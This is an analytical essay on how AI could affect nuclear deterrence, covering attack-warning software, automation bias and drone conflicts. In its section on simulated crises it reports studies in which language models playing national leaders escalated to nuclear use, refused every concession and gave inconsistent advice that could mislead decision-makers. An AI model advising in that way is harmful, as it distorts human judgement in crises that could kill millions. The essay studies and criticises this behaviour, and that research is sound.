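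An uncrewed nuclear bomber would be easier to call back, because it could receive radio signals unless an opponent jammed them. Its main attraction is endurance. Suppose a crewed bomber can fly for 24 hours with refuelling and then needs 48 hours on the ground. A third of the fleet can be airborne at any time, safe from an attack on its airfields. If an uncrewed version could fly for 72 hours and then needed the same 48 hours on the ground, the share would rise to 60 per cent, or 12 aircraft in a fleet of 20 instead of about seven.

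The American air force has been wary of taking crews out of nuclear bombers. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded its nuclear bombers and missiles, said he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for aircraft with a nuclear mission. A state with survivable submarines gains little from removing bomber crews. A state that distrusts its pilots or fears losing its whole force on the ground is more tempted to do so.

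### Could AI end mutual assured destruction?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI is unlikely to end mutual assured destruction, a case they also made in a Foreign Affairs article. An attacker could try to prevent retaliation by destroying the opponent's weapons, disabling its command system or intercepting its missiles, but the opponent has countermeasures against each, many of them simple, such as a net over a road. The attacker would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, in an operation it could never rehearse. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty would believe it, and would then risk the country on it.

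They add that governments do not always use the power they have. The United States did not exploit its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would accept such an attack. Technical superiority also did not bring victory in Vietnam and Afghanistan. These examples show that political restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence of how a government would act if it believed it was about to lose its own deterrent.

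One reply is that the attacker does not need near-perfect success in any single contest, because the terms of the formula multiply. Suppose it destroys 95 of 100 warheads, has an even chance of blocking the launch order, and stops 80 per cent of whatever is fired. The expected retaliation is

100 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

or half a warhead. With c and d at their original values of 0.9, the attacker would have had to destroy more than 99 of the 100 to achieve this. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the same point without the arithmetic, arguing that neither a first strike nor a missile shield would be enough alone but that a combination might be.

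The combination still leaves about a 34 per cent chance that at least one warhead lands, assuming that each of the five surviving warheads gets through or fails independently once the order has gone out. It also depends on three systems that the attacker has never used together. Against 1,000 warheads, the same performance would let five through on average. Whether these risks are acceptable is a political question. Winter-Levy notes that most academic theorists regard even a small retaliation as prohibitive, whereas American policy has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing 20 as worth pursuing.

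The more serious reply is that countermeasures protect a state only if it can build them before its rival exploits the new weakness. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress in AI could create periods of danger, and that some of the progress might be invisible. A state can see a rival put up thousands of new satellites, which would take years, but it might never learn that the rival's software had begun to locate the state's launchers in data the rival already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt such a tool than a laboratory takes to invent it, but they do not claim to know how long.

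*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the outcome would depend on whether the threatened state had its own AI industry. China could probably use AI to strengthen its forces fast enough to keep an American attack too uncertain to attempt. Russia has a much larger arsenal but, in the essay's view, almost no capacity to compete in AI, so its weapons would only give it more time. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm. This ranking is speculative and assumes a far greater technological leap than any yet seen in military equipment. The essay does identify a gap in the case for optimism, which assumes the weaker side can keep responding.

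The essay also describes how a state could get around nuclear deterrence while leaving its rival's arsenal intact. With a large lead in AI, it could build overwhelming conventional strength and then demand a series of small concessions, none worth a nuclear war. Winter-Levy replies that economic superiority has given the United States and South Korea little power over North Korea on the issues it cares about most. The essay concedes, however, that nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear response. A leader who relied on the red line to know when to stop would therefore keep making demands until one provoked that response.

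## Machine learning in attack warning and advice to leaders

A government that fears losing its missiles or its communications in a first strike may order retaliation before the enemy's warheads land. A false warning could therefore start a nuclear war. Machine learning can help officers judge whether a sensor has detected a real attack, and language models can summarise the crisis for the leader who has to respond.

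### From a sensor alert to a decision

Infrared satellites usually detect an attack first, from the heat of the missiles' engines. Ground radars can confirm it only later, when the missiles rise above the horizon. The table gives illustrative times for the steps from the first alert to the launch of missiles in response.

| Step | Minutes without machine learning | Minutes with it | How machine learning could add error |
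|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects a launch | 1 | 1 | Little |
| Officers and software judge whether it is real | 5 | 2 | The software misreads an unfamiliar signal with high confidence |
| Commanders brief the leader | 4 | 3 | A computer-written summary leaves out a doubt |
| The order goes out and the missiles launch | 5 | 5 | Little, if people still send the order |

If the enemy's missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, the leader has to decide by minute 25, because the last step takes five minutes. With machine learning, the briefing ends at minute 6 instead of minute 10, which leaves the leader 19 minutes to decide instead of 15. If the missiles come from a nearby submarine and take ten minutes, the deadline is minute 5, so the briefing ends too late with or without machine learning.

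Faster analysis gives a leader extra time at the beginning, when there is least evidence, but leaves the deadline unchanged. Suppose the radars can first detect the missiles at minute 12. With faster analysis, a leader who decides as soon as the briefing ends would act six minutes before the radars could confirm the attack, instead of two. A leader who waits for the radars would have 13 minutes left in either case.

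### The false alarm of 1983 and VRYAN

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

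The warning system used rules written by engineers, not machine learning. A program trained on many examples of such reflections might have recognised this one, but a new system would have had few examples to learn from. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles drew on his knowledge of nuclear strategy, which would not have affected the output of a program trained only to recognise heat signatures.

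The alarm came when Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had begun a programme called VRYAN to look for signs of one. Its officers abroad reported details such as how many lights were on at night in government buildings. The programme also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. Moscow treated the officers' alarming reports as evidence, but Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe these reports and sent them because Moscow had asked for them.

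VRYAN did not use machine learning either, but a system that does could fail in the same way if its training data came from people looking only for signs of attack. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a Soviet computer system biased by selective data, evidently VRYAN, as a warning about AI. VRYAN's reports could make leaders expect an attack, while Petrov's alarm could persuade them that one had started.

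### How likely an alarm is to be real

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was beforehand:

**chance that an alarm is real = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)**

Here b is the prior chance of an attack on a given day, h is the chance that the system detects an attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. Suppose the system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm in 10,000 days, or about one every 27 years.

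| Prior chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000,000 | About 1% |
| One in 10,000 | About 50% |
| One in 1,000 | About 91% |

Over a million days, the system would give about 100 false alarms with either the first prior or the last, but it would detect one attack with the first and 999 with the last. The officer on duty would see the same message each time. Petrov's scepticism would almost always be right in peacetime, but in a severe crisis it could be more likely to be wrong than right.

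This makes a false alarm much more dangerous in a crisis, because leaders have good reason to believe it. They may also overestimate the prior chance of attack. If that chance is still one in a million but they think it is one in 1,000, they will treat an alarm with a 1 per cent chance of being real as 91 per cent likely to be real. False alarms may also become more frequent in a crisis, when both sides hold exercises, move forces and jam each other's sensors. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold and the prior chance of attack were one in 1,000, an alarm would have only an even chance of being real, but leaders who relied on the peacetime rate would still put the chance at 91 per cent.

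A better warning system makes each alarm more convincing. If machine learning cut false alarms to one in 100,000 days, an alarm in peacetime would have a 9 per cent chance of being real instead of 1 per cent. Because false alarms would be so rare, the officers on duty would have almost no experience of recognising one.

### Training and testing without a real attack

Developers who have to train warning software on simulated attacks can add recordings of missile tests and space launches, but these usually show one rocket leaving a known site, not hundreds launched at once. A simulation contains only the conditions its designers thought of, so the unusual sunlight of September 1983 would have appeared in a Soviet simulation only if an engineer had foreseen it.

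Testing is just as difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that a system gives no more than one false alarm in 10,000 days, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. To be equally confident that it detects at least 99.9 per cent of attacks, they would need it to detect about 3,000 attacks in a row. A simulator can run that many trials quickly, but the results only show how the system performs in simulation. If a supplier claimed the 99.9 per cent detection rate used in the calculation above, nobody could therefore verify it in the real world.

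Performance can also fall when conditions change. An opponent may introduce a missile whose engine burns differently, or a satellite's sensor may deteriorate with age. The software's reported confidence may stay just as high, as it did with the US Air Force's experimental target-recognition program.

Someone could also deceive the software with adversarial examples or corrupted training data. An attacker would mainly want to hide its missiles. It could also cause repeated false alarms until officers stopped trusting the system, though this would risk provoking the retaliation it wanted to avoid. Because of such weaknesses in the software, Horowitz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to use in nuclear operations without human control, and they expected cautious government agencies to adopt it slowly there.

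### Do people check the software?

Officers can stop a false alarm from reaching the leader only if they question it. In the example, a false alarm reaches the leader about every 270 years if officers catch nine in ten, but about every 55 years if they catch only half. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, could therefore cancel much of the benefit of better software.

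*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested people's reliance on AI by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After practice with feedback, some participants received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, with high or low confidence, and the suggestion was sometimes wrong. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, while those with a little knowledge were more likely to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most.

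Military training may reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and concluded that the military group was less prone to this bias and judged AI more accurately. It recommends similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers, who are closer to the people who would assess a nuclear warning. Assessing such a warning would also be harder than identifying aircraft, because an officer might see only one serious alarm in a career and would have no earlier mistakes to learn from.

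*What is Human in Judgment?* also points out that standing orders can cause the same harm as automation bias. If the rules require officers to pass on every alert that the software rates above 95 per cent, even a sceptical officer may have no authority to stop a false one.

### Language models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A language model could still influence those decisions through what it tells a leader. If its summary convinced a leader that the chance of an attack that day was one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, an alarm that would otherwise have seemed 50 per cent likely to be real would seem 91 per cent likely. Researchers have not measured this effect directly. Most have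 asked models to play a national leader or adviser and recorded how far the models escalate.

An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five language models. Each model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, ten times in each of three scenarios. The countries could choose from 27 types of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the whole period.

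In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose nuclear actions about 0.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose them. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 per cent of the time, but companies did not offer that version to ordinary users. Rivera and colleagues called their results a proof of concept, and developers have since replaced all five models.

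Nuclear use was far more common in a newer experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached strategic nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, while in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level and a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

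GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them. In games with a deadline, it won 75 per cent and used the weapons in every one. The deadline set a known last turn, on which a losing player had little reason to hold back. It did not reduce the model's time to think, so the resemblance to the pressure of an attack warning is limited. Payne notes that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

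Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use when they asked models single multiple-choice questions. They tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8 to 23 per cent of the time, but chose nuclear use itself less than 2 per cent of the time.

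Part of the gap between 2 and 95 per cent arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both players made a choice each turn, so a typical game had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest may be because Payne's players were trying to win and could respond to each other's attacks.

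### Changing the question, changing the advice

A model may also give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. On escalation, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who saw only one answer would receive a clear recommendation and a reason for it, without knowing that the model might have recommended something else.

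The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising some countries than others, on average in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that the difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear policies.

Language can have an even larger effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. However, launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilian deaths. The game therefore tests restraint against a defenceless opponent rather than deterrence between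 nuclear powers.

Users can reduce escalation by changing a model's settings or instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

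Their result also gives a reason for caution, because they changed the model's advice substantially by adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words, and a leader reading the final summary might never see those words. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. An adviser that always recommended backing down would have a low escalation score but might encourage an opponent to attack.

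### Comparison with human players

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) provide the closest comparison of language models with people. They had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, play a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, then had models simulate teams playing the same game. The game had no nuclear options. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine.

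GPT-4 and GPT-4o selected automated targeting with an AI weapon more often than the experts did, but all three models also selected holding fire unless fired upon more often than the experts. The models represented disagreement poorly. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the result, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony".

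Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players, so their results cannot show that a model is more likely than a national leader to use nuclear weapons. No leader has used one since 1945, but leaders' decisions had real consequences, unlike moves in a game, and nobody has tested a large number of leaders in Payne's games.

Real command systems would also differ from the experiments. A model would probably have access to secret documents, follow instructions that officials had tested, and be one source of advice among many. Leaders could ask for more information, consult allies or ignore the model. Jensen and colleagues did not include asking for information or consulting allies among the possible answers, although a cautious adviser might well suggest either. The experiments are more useful as evidence about testing, since a model that seems restrained in one trial may behave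 differently with another deadline, language or instruction.

### Would leaders use the extra time to wait?

The case that AI would make nuclear war less likely is stronger for attack warning than for advice from language models. Horowitz and colleagues argue that well-designed automation could process information faster and give leaders more time in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks.

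Comparing different sensors could bring the largest benefit. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the satellite system in the earlier example, and the two make errors independently. In a crisis with a prior of one in 1,000, a satellite alarm alone has a 91 per cent chance of being real. If the radar sees nothing when real missiles would be in its view, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. In peacetime, with a prior of one in a million, alarms from both sensors would raise the chance of a real attack to 99 per cent.

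Software could quickly compare satellite and radar warnings, but it could also cause both systems to fail together. If one in ten false satellite alarms were accompanied by a false radar alarm, an alarm from both systems in peacetime would have only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. Shared errors are more likely if the same program interprets data from both sensors or if developers train both systems on the same simulated attacks.

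Fewer false alarms would also make limited wars less dangerous, which could make them more attractive. If one side's warning system averages one false alarm in 10,000 days, it has about a 0.6 per cent chance of giving one during an eight-week war like Kargil. If that side's leaders would launch in half of those cases, false alarms add about 0.3 percentage points to p, the chance that a limited attack escalates to nuclear war.

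In the earlier example of an attack with cheap uncrewed weapons, the attack is no longer worthwhile for the attacker once p exceeds 0.7 per cent. If other causes account for a risk of 0.5 per cent and false alarms add 0.3 percentage points, the total of 0.8 per cent deters the attack. Eliminating false alarms lowers the total to 0.5 per cent, which makes the attack worthwhile again. Few leaders could estimate the risk this precisely, but the example shows how safer warning could contribute to the stability–instability paradox.

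The extra time could also disappear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to develop AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. If warning software saves four minutes but the opponent's new weapons arrive four minutes sooner, the leader gains no time. The paper also doubts that every nuclear power would keep humans in control, because automated launch might appeal to a state that is losing ground. It accepts, however, that AI might make more rational decisions.

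Whether leaders would use any extra time to wait depends mostly on how much of their force they could lose by waiting. If 90 per cent of it would survive an attack, they would risk losing a tenth, but if only 5 per cent would survive, they would risk losing almost all of it and would still feel pressure to launch before the deadline. Leaders with vulnerable forces therefore need the extra minutes most but are least likely to use them to wait. None of the experiments gave people more time and measured whether they waited.

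A government could make waiting more likely by requiring confirmation from a second kind of sensor before anyone may order a launch. In the earlier timetable, this would still leave 13 minutes to decide. If the missiles took only ten minutes to arrive, they would land before that confirmation. The government could therefore safely adopt the rule only if enough of its force would survive the strike.

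## Autonomous weapons in limited conflict between nuclear states

Drones and other uncrewed weapons let a government attack a nuclear-armed rival without risking its own soldiers. In the earlier example, this halved the conventional cost (k) of a limited attack and made the attack worthwhile, while the chance of nuclear escalation (p) stayed constant. Uncrewed weapons can also raise or lower p, depending on how governments react to losing them, how fast the weapons act and what they hit.

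| Mechanism | Main effect | If the red-line model is right | If the brinkmanship model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker risks no crew | Lowers k, so attacks become more frequent | Leaders attack more often and trust that the fighting will stay limited | Leaders attack more often, but each attack shows less resolve |
| A government that loses a drone has no dead to avenge | Milder replies, which lower p | Leaders trust the red line more and attack more freely | There is less danger to exploit |
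| Machines act faster than leaders can | Less time for restraint, which raises p | Leaders may cross the line before they notice | The danger puts pressure on both sides |
| Conventional weapons threaten nuclear forces | Raises p and encourages early nuclear use | The attacker may not know where the line is | The attacker can threaten those forces to gain leverage |

The first two mechanisms partly offset each other. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on a talk about his book. Suppose two rivals using crewed aircraft clash once a decade, and each clash has a 1 per cent chance of causing nuclear war. If drones cut that chance to 0.2 per cent but lead to eight clashes a decade, the total risk per decade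 rises to about 1.6 per cent. With four clashes, it falls to about 0.8 per cent. In this example, drones make nuclear war less likely only if there are fewer than five clashes a decade.

### When the lost aircraft has no crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) proposes that losing a drone rather than a crewed aircraft gives leaders less reason to weaken the opponent's forces and makes them less angry. Because real incidents differ in many ways at once, he tested the idea with wargames that were identical except for whether the aircraft had a crew.

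The 28 players, all with military experience, formed seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response to a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and Dakastan. Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

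| Team's plan or concern | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the crash site | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Of the seven teams, only the three that had lost a crew chose strikes. If the crew had made no difference, random assignment would have produced this exact match only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who on average chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths do not fully explain the difference.

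The teams that lost a drone still proposed responses, such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, escorting later drones with fighters, or flying a show of force near the border. Lin-Greenberg adds that repeated losses could bring a harsher response. He ran another wargame, which showed that leaders might shoot down a rival's drones more readily if they expected no retaliation.

The wargame's players were all American, and they faced a written scenario instead of an opposing team. It tested reactions to the loss of an unarmed aircraft, not to an attack by an armed one. A government that responds mildly to losing a drone may still retaliate strongly when an enemy drone kills its soldiers.

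### Signals from uncrewed weapons

A weapon whose loss matters little may also be less useful for showing resolve. In wargames described in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019), some participants chose a crewed B-2 bomber over an uncrewed version because the crew showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both. Lin-Greenberg told the newspaper that the crewed bomber signalled resolve, while the uncrewed one signalled capability. It remained unclear whether Chinese or Russian officers would react as the American players did.

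RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports similar results from a wargame about conventional conflict in which players used AI and autonomous systems. Crewed systems seemed better for deterrence, although replacing them with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Players also tried to signal resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems, which resembles an automated nuclear threat on a smaller scale.

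The speed of the autonomous systems also caused inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act escalates a conflict although nobody intended it to. It differs from accidental escalation, in which something malfunctions. An autonomous weapon can cause inadvertent escalation while working exactly as designed, if an opponent mistakes its routine defensive reaction for the start of a larger attack. RAND calls its study exploratory, and one wargame cannot show how often this would happen.

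### How machine speed could remove a pause

Suppose each exchange of fire has a 1 per cent chance of convincing one side that a much larger attack has begun. If officers take an hour to approve each reply, leaders may be able to intervene after one exchange. If automated systems reply every two minutes, 30 exchanges occur in that hour, and the chance of at least one such misjudgment rises to about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰).

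Some writers call a conflict that escalates this way a "flash war", and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this worry in its review of the debate. But machine speed can also prevent escalation. A defence that quickly shoots down incoming drones reduces the damage and with it the pressure to retaliate. The danger depends on which decisions a commander automates. Software that is allowed to intercept a drone but not to fire at its launch site can act very fast without adding to the exchange of strikes.

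RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A human officer might recognise a deliberate near miss as a warning, while a targeting program might detect only a missile passing close to a ship.

Rivals could reduce these risks by agreeing in advance how uncrewed craft should behave near each other. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement to prevent incidents at sea. Breaking Defense reports that a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution led to a similar recommendation. The United States and China both plan large fleets of uncrewed craft in the Pacific, and the game's organisers urged Washington to take the lead in writing rules to keep them from colliding.

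### Two fictional wars over Taiwan

Johnson uses two short stories set in 2030 to challenge the red-line model. In the first, China and the United States have rushed out AI programs that advise their leaders, before engineers have finished testing them. False information and cyber intrusions spread as the crisis develops.

| Time | Event in the first story |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with and sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel |
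| 07:20 | After signs that Chinese nuclear launchers are moving, the American program recommends a show of force |
| 07:25 | The White House approves a flight by an autonomous strategic bomber |
| 07:45 | The Chinese program recommends conventional strikes on American targets such as Guam |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders approve the strikes |
| 07:55 | The American program recommends a limited nuclear response |

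The nuclear exchange that follows kills millions of people. The sequence up to the nuclear recommendation takes 85 minutes, but humans approve the bomber flight and the Chinese strikes, and neither side uses fully autonomous weapons. The story therefore illustrates the danger of leaders trusting bad advice more than the danger of autonomous weapons.

In the second story, weapons do act alone. China invades Taiwan, and a group of its drones receives a warning that an American aircraft carrier is approaching. Low on power and out of contact with their controllers, the drones disable the carrier without human approval. The United States responds by sending a B-21 bomber with uncrewed escorts to attack the Yulin naval base, which houses Chinese nuclear missile submarines. Chinese leaders conclude that the Americans are trying to destroy China's nuclear deterrent. They strike bases in Japan and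 Guam, and explode a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii as a warning.

Johnson concludes that the limit that a nuclear stalemate supposedly places on escalation is "illusory". His stories plausibly describe how leaders could exceed a limit they meant to respect, but they cannot show how likely this is, because he chose what happened at every step. He says the stories are meant to illustrate rather than predict, and notes that commanders in the first one might have gained time and avoided the war.

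The first scenario needs roughly six things to go wrong. If each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all six happen once the crisis begins is about 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is below 2 per cent. A reader could find every step believable and still not know which figure is closer. Nuclear war could also start in other ways, so even a precise figure for this scenario would not give the total risk.

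The stories also fit the brinkmanship model less closely than Johnson suggests. They cast doubt on the red-line assumption that p is close to zero. But brinkmanship also requires leaders to use the danger for leverage, and in the first story most of the danger surprises everyone. The explosion off Hawaii is a better example of brinkmanship, since China deliberately takes a nuclear risk to make the United States stop.

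Johnson cites some supporting evidence from a 2022 wargame about Taiwan at the Center for a New American Security, in which each side crossed red lines it did not know the other had. A wargame is a better test than a story because the players choose their own moves and the designer does not write the ending, though the designer still chooses the starting conditions.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

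The strike on Yulin is an example of entanglement, in which conventional and nuclear forces share bases, weapons or communications, so an attack on one also affects the other. In his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*, nuclear-policy scholar James Acton argued that vulnerable command systems make an inadvertent nuclear war more likely.

China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Suppose a country has 60 launchers with conventional missiles and 40 with nuclear ones, and they look alike. An attacker trying to stop conventional missile strikes destroys 50 launchers without knowing which kind they are. On average, 20 of these are nuclear, which is half the country's nuclear launchers. The attacker never intended to weaken the nuclear force, but the country cannot tell whether the losses were a mistake or the start of a disarming attack.

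Machine learning could make mistaken strikes on nuclear launchers more common by helping an attacker find more launchers during a conventional war, as in the launcher hunts in Iran. It would help prevent these mistakes only if it could also distinguish nuclear launchers from conventional ones. The launchers' owner may not want an attacker to be able to do this, because an attacker who knew which launchers carried nuclear weapons could also target them deliberately.

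Under the red-line model, entanglement matters because an attacker may cross a red line without knowing it. A leader who prefers brinkmanship could exploit this by threatening a base that houses both conventional and nuclear forces, leaving the opponent unsure what will happen next.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The most direct evidence about drone use between nuclear powers comes from the fighting between India and Pakistan on 7–10 May 2025. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst direct military violence between the two countries since Kargil. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people at a tourist site in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and, on 7 May, struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir with missiles, bombs, artillery and some drones.

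The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what followed but warns that both governments' claims are hard to check. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft on the first day. Neither country's crewed aircraft appear to have entered the other's airspace during the fighting, because both sides feared air defences. From the night of 7–8 May, drones became one of the main ways to attack beyond Kashmir.

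India said that Pakistan sent drones towards 15 places on the first night, and later said there had been several hundred attacks. According to Indian press reports, most of the drones were cheap, basic models, perhaps meant to clutter radar screens and reveal where the air defences were. India's defences appear to have stopped most of them. India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target, and said it had disabled a radar in Lahore.

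These weapons were uncrewed but did not use especially advanced AI. A Harpy homes in on radar signals without an operator choosing the individual radar, a form of autonomy that predates modern machine learning. The newer Harop also has a camera that lets an operator select a target or call off an attack. Little public evidence shows how often either side let a weapon choose its own target, so the fighting is a better test of uncrewed weapons than of decisions made at machine speed.

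The loitering munitions also had little military effect. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* argues that they destroyed very few air-defence systems for the number launched. It predicts that India and Pakistan will both rely more on long-range missiles that home in on radars. Those missiles fly much faster than loitering munitions, which would leave less time to judge an attack.

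Both governments tried to keep the fighting limited, but they disagreed about what counted as a proportionate response. India said it had replied to Pakistan's drones "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan publicly denied having sent any drones, so the Indian reply looked to many Pakistanis like an unprovoked attack. The Stimson Center also points out that even Pakistanis who believed India's account may have seen strikes on Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, as escalation, because Pakistan's drones had gone towards much smaller places.

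Lin-Greenberg's results would not have predicted this dispute, because the two governments were reacting to what the drones had attacked rather than to the loss of their own drones. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* likewise says that the widespread use of drones made it harder for both armed forces to interpret the escalation ladder, the sequence of steps from minor clashes to all-out war.

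On 9 May American officials received what CNN called "alarming intelligence", and Vice President J.D. Vance phoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn that dramatic escalation was highly probable. That night Pakistan fired conventional short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and India widened its attacks. According to the New York Times, India's targets included the Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. An attack on a conventional target so close to the headquarters could easily have looked like a threat to nuclear command.

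The two countries accepted a ceasefire on 10 May. It broke down within hours but then held (Grare, 2025, *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*). The Stimson Center credits the United States with a major role in the final hours, while India maintains that the two armed forces settled the matter directly. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died, many of them in ordinary exchanges of fire across the Line of Control.

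Supporters of the red-line model can point out that India and Pakistan exchanged drones and missiles for four days without using nuclear weapons, and made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. Some officials and analysts have apparently drawn a similar lesson. *India Pakistan Drone Skirmishes Signal New Era in Regional Military Rivalry*, a Reuters report carried by StratNews Global, drew on interviews with 15 people. Two of them expected more drone use because small attacks need not risk personnel or provoke uncontrollable escalation.

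Supporters of the brinkmanship model can reply that the attacks grew more serious and that the fear of nuclear war brought in the United States. The Diplomat (2025) reports that some analysts think it is risky to treat drones as a less escalatory option for India and Pakistan. If leaders on both sides come to believe drones are safe, they may use them more often or against more sensitive targets, and p could rise.

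### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025

Three weeks later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack part of Russia's nuclear force. The Ukrainian security service, the SBU, launched them from lorries it had secretly moved near several Russian air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but which Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

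Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. Russia acknowledged only that several aircraft had caught fire. The American estimate is lower partly because a damaged aircraft may be repairable, but it is still a serious loss, since Russia no longer builds either type of bomber.

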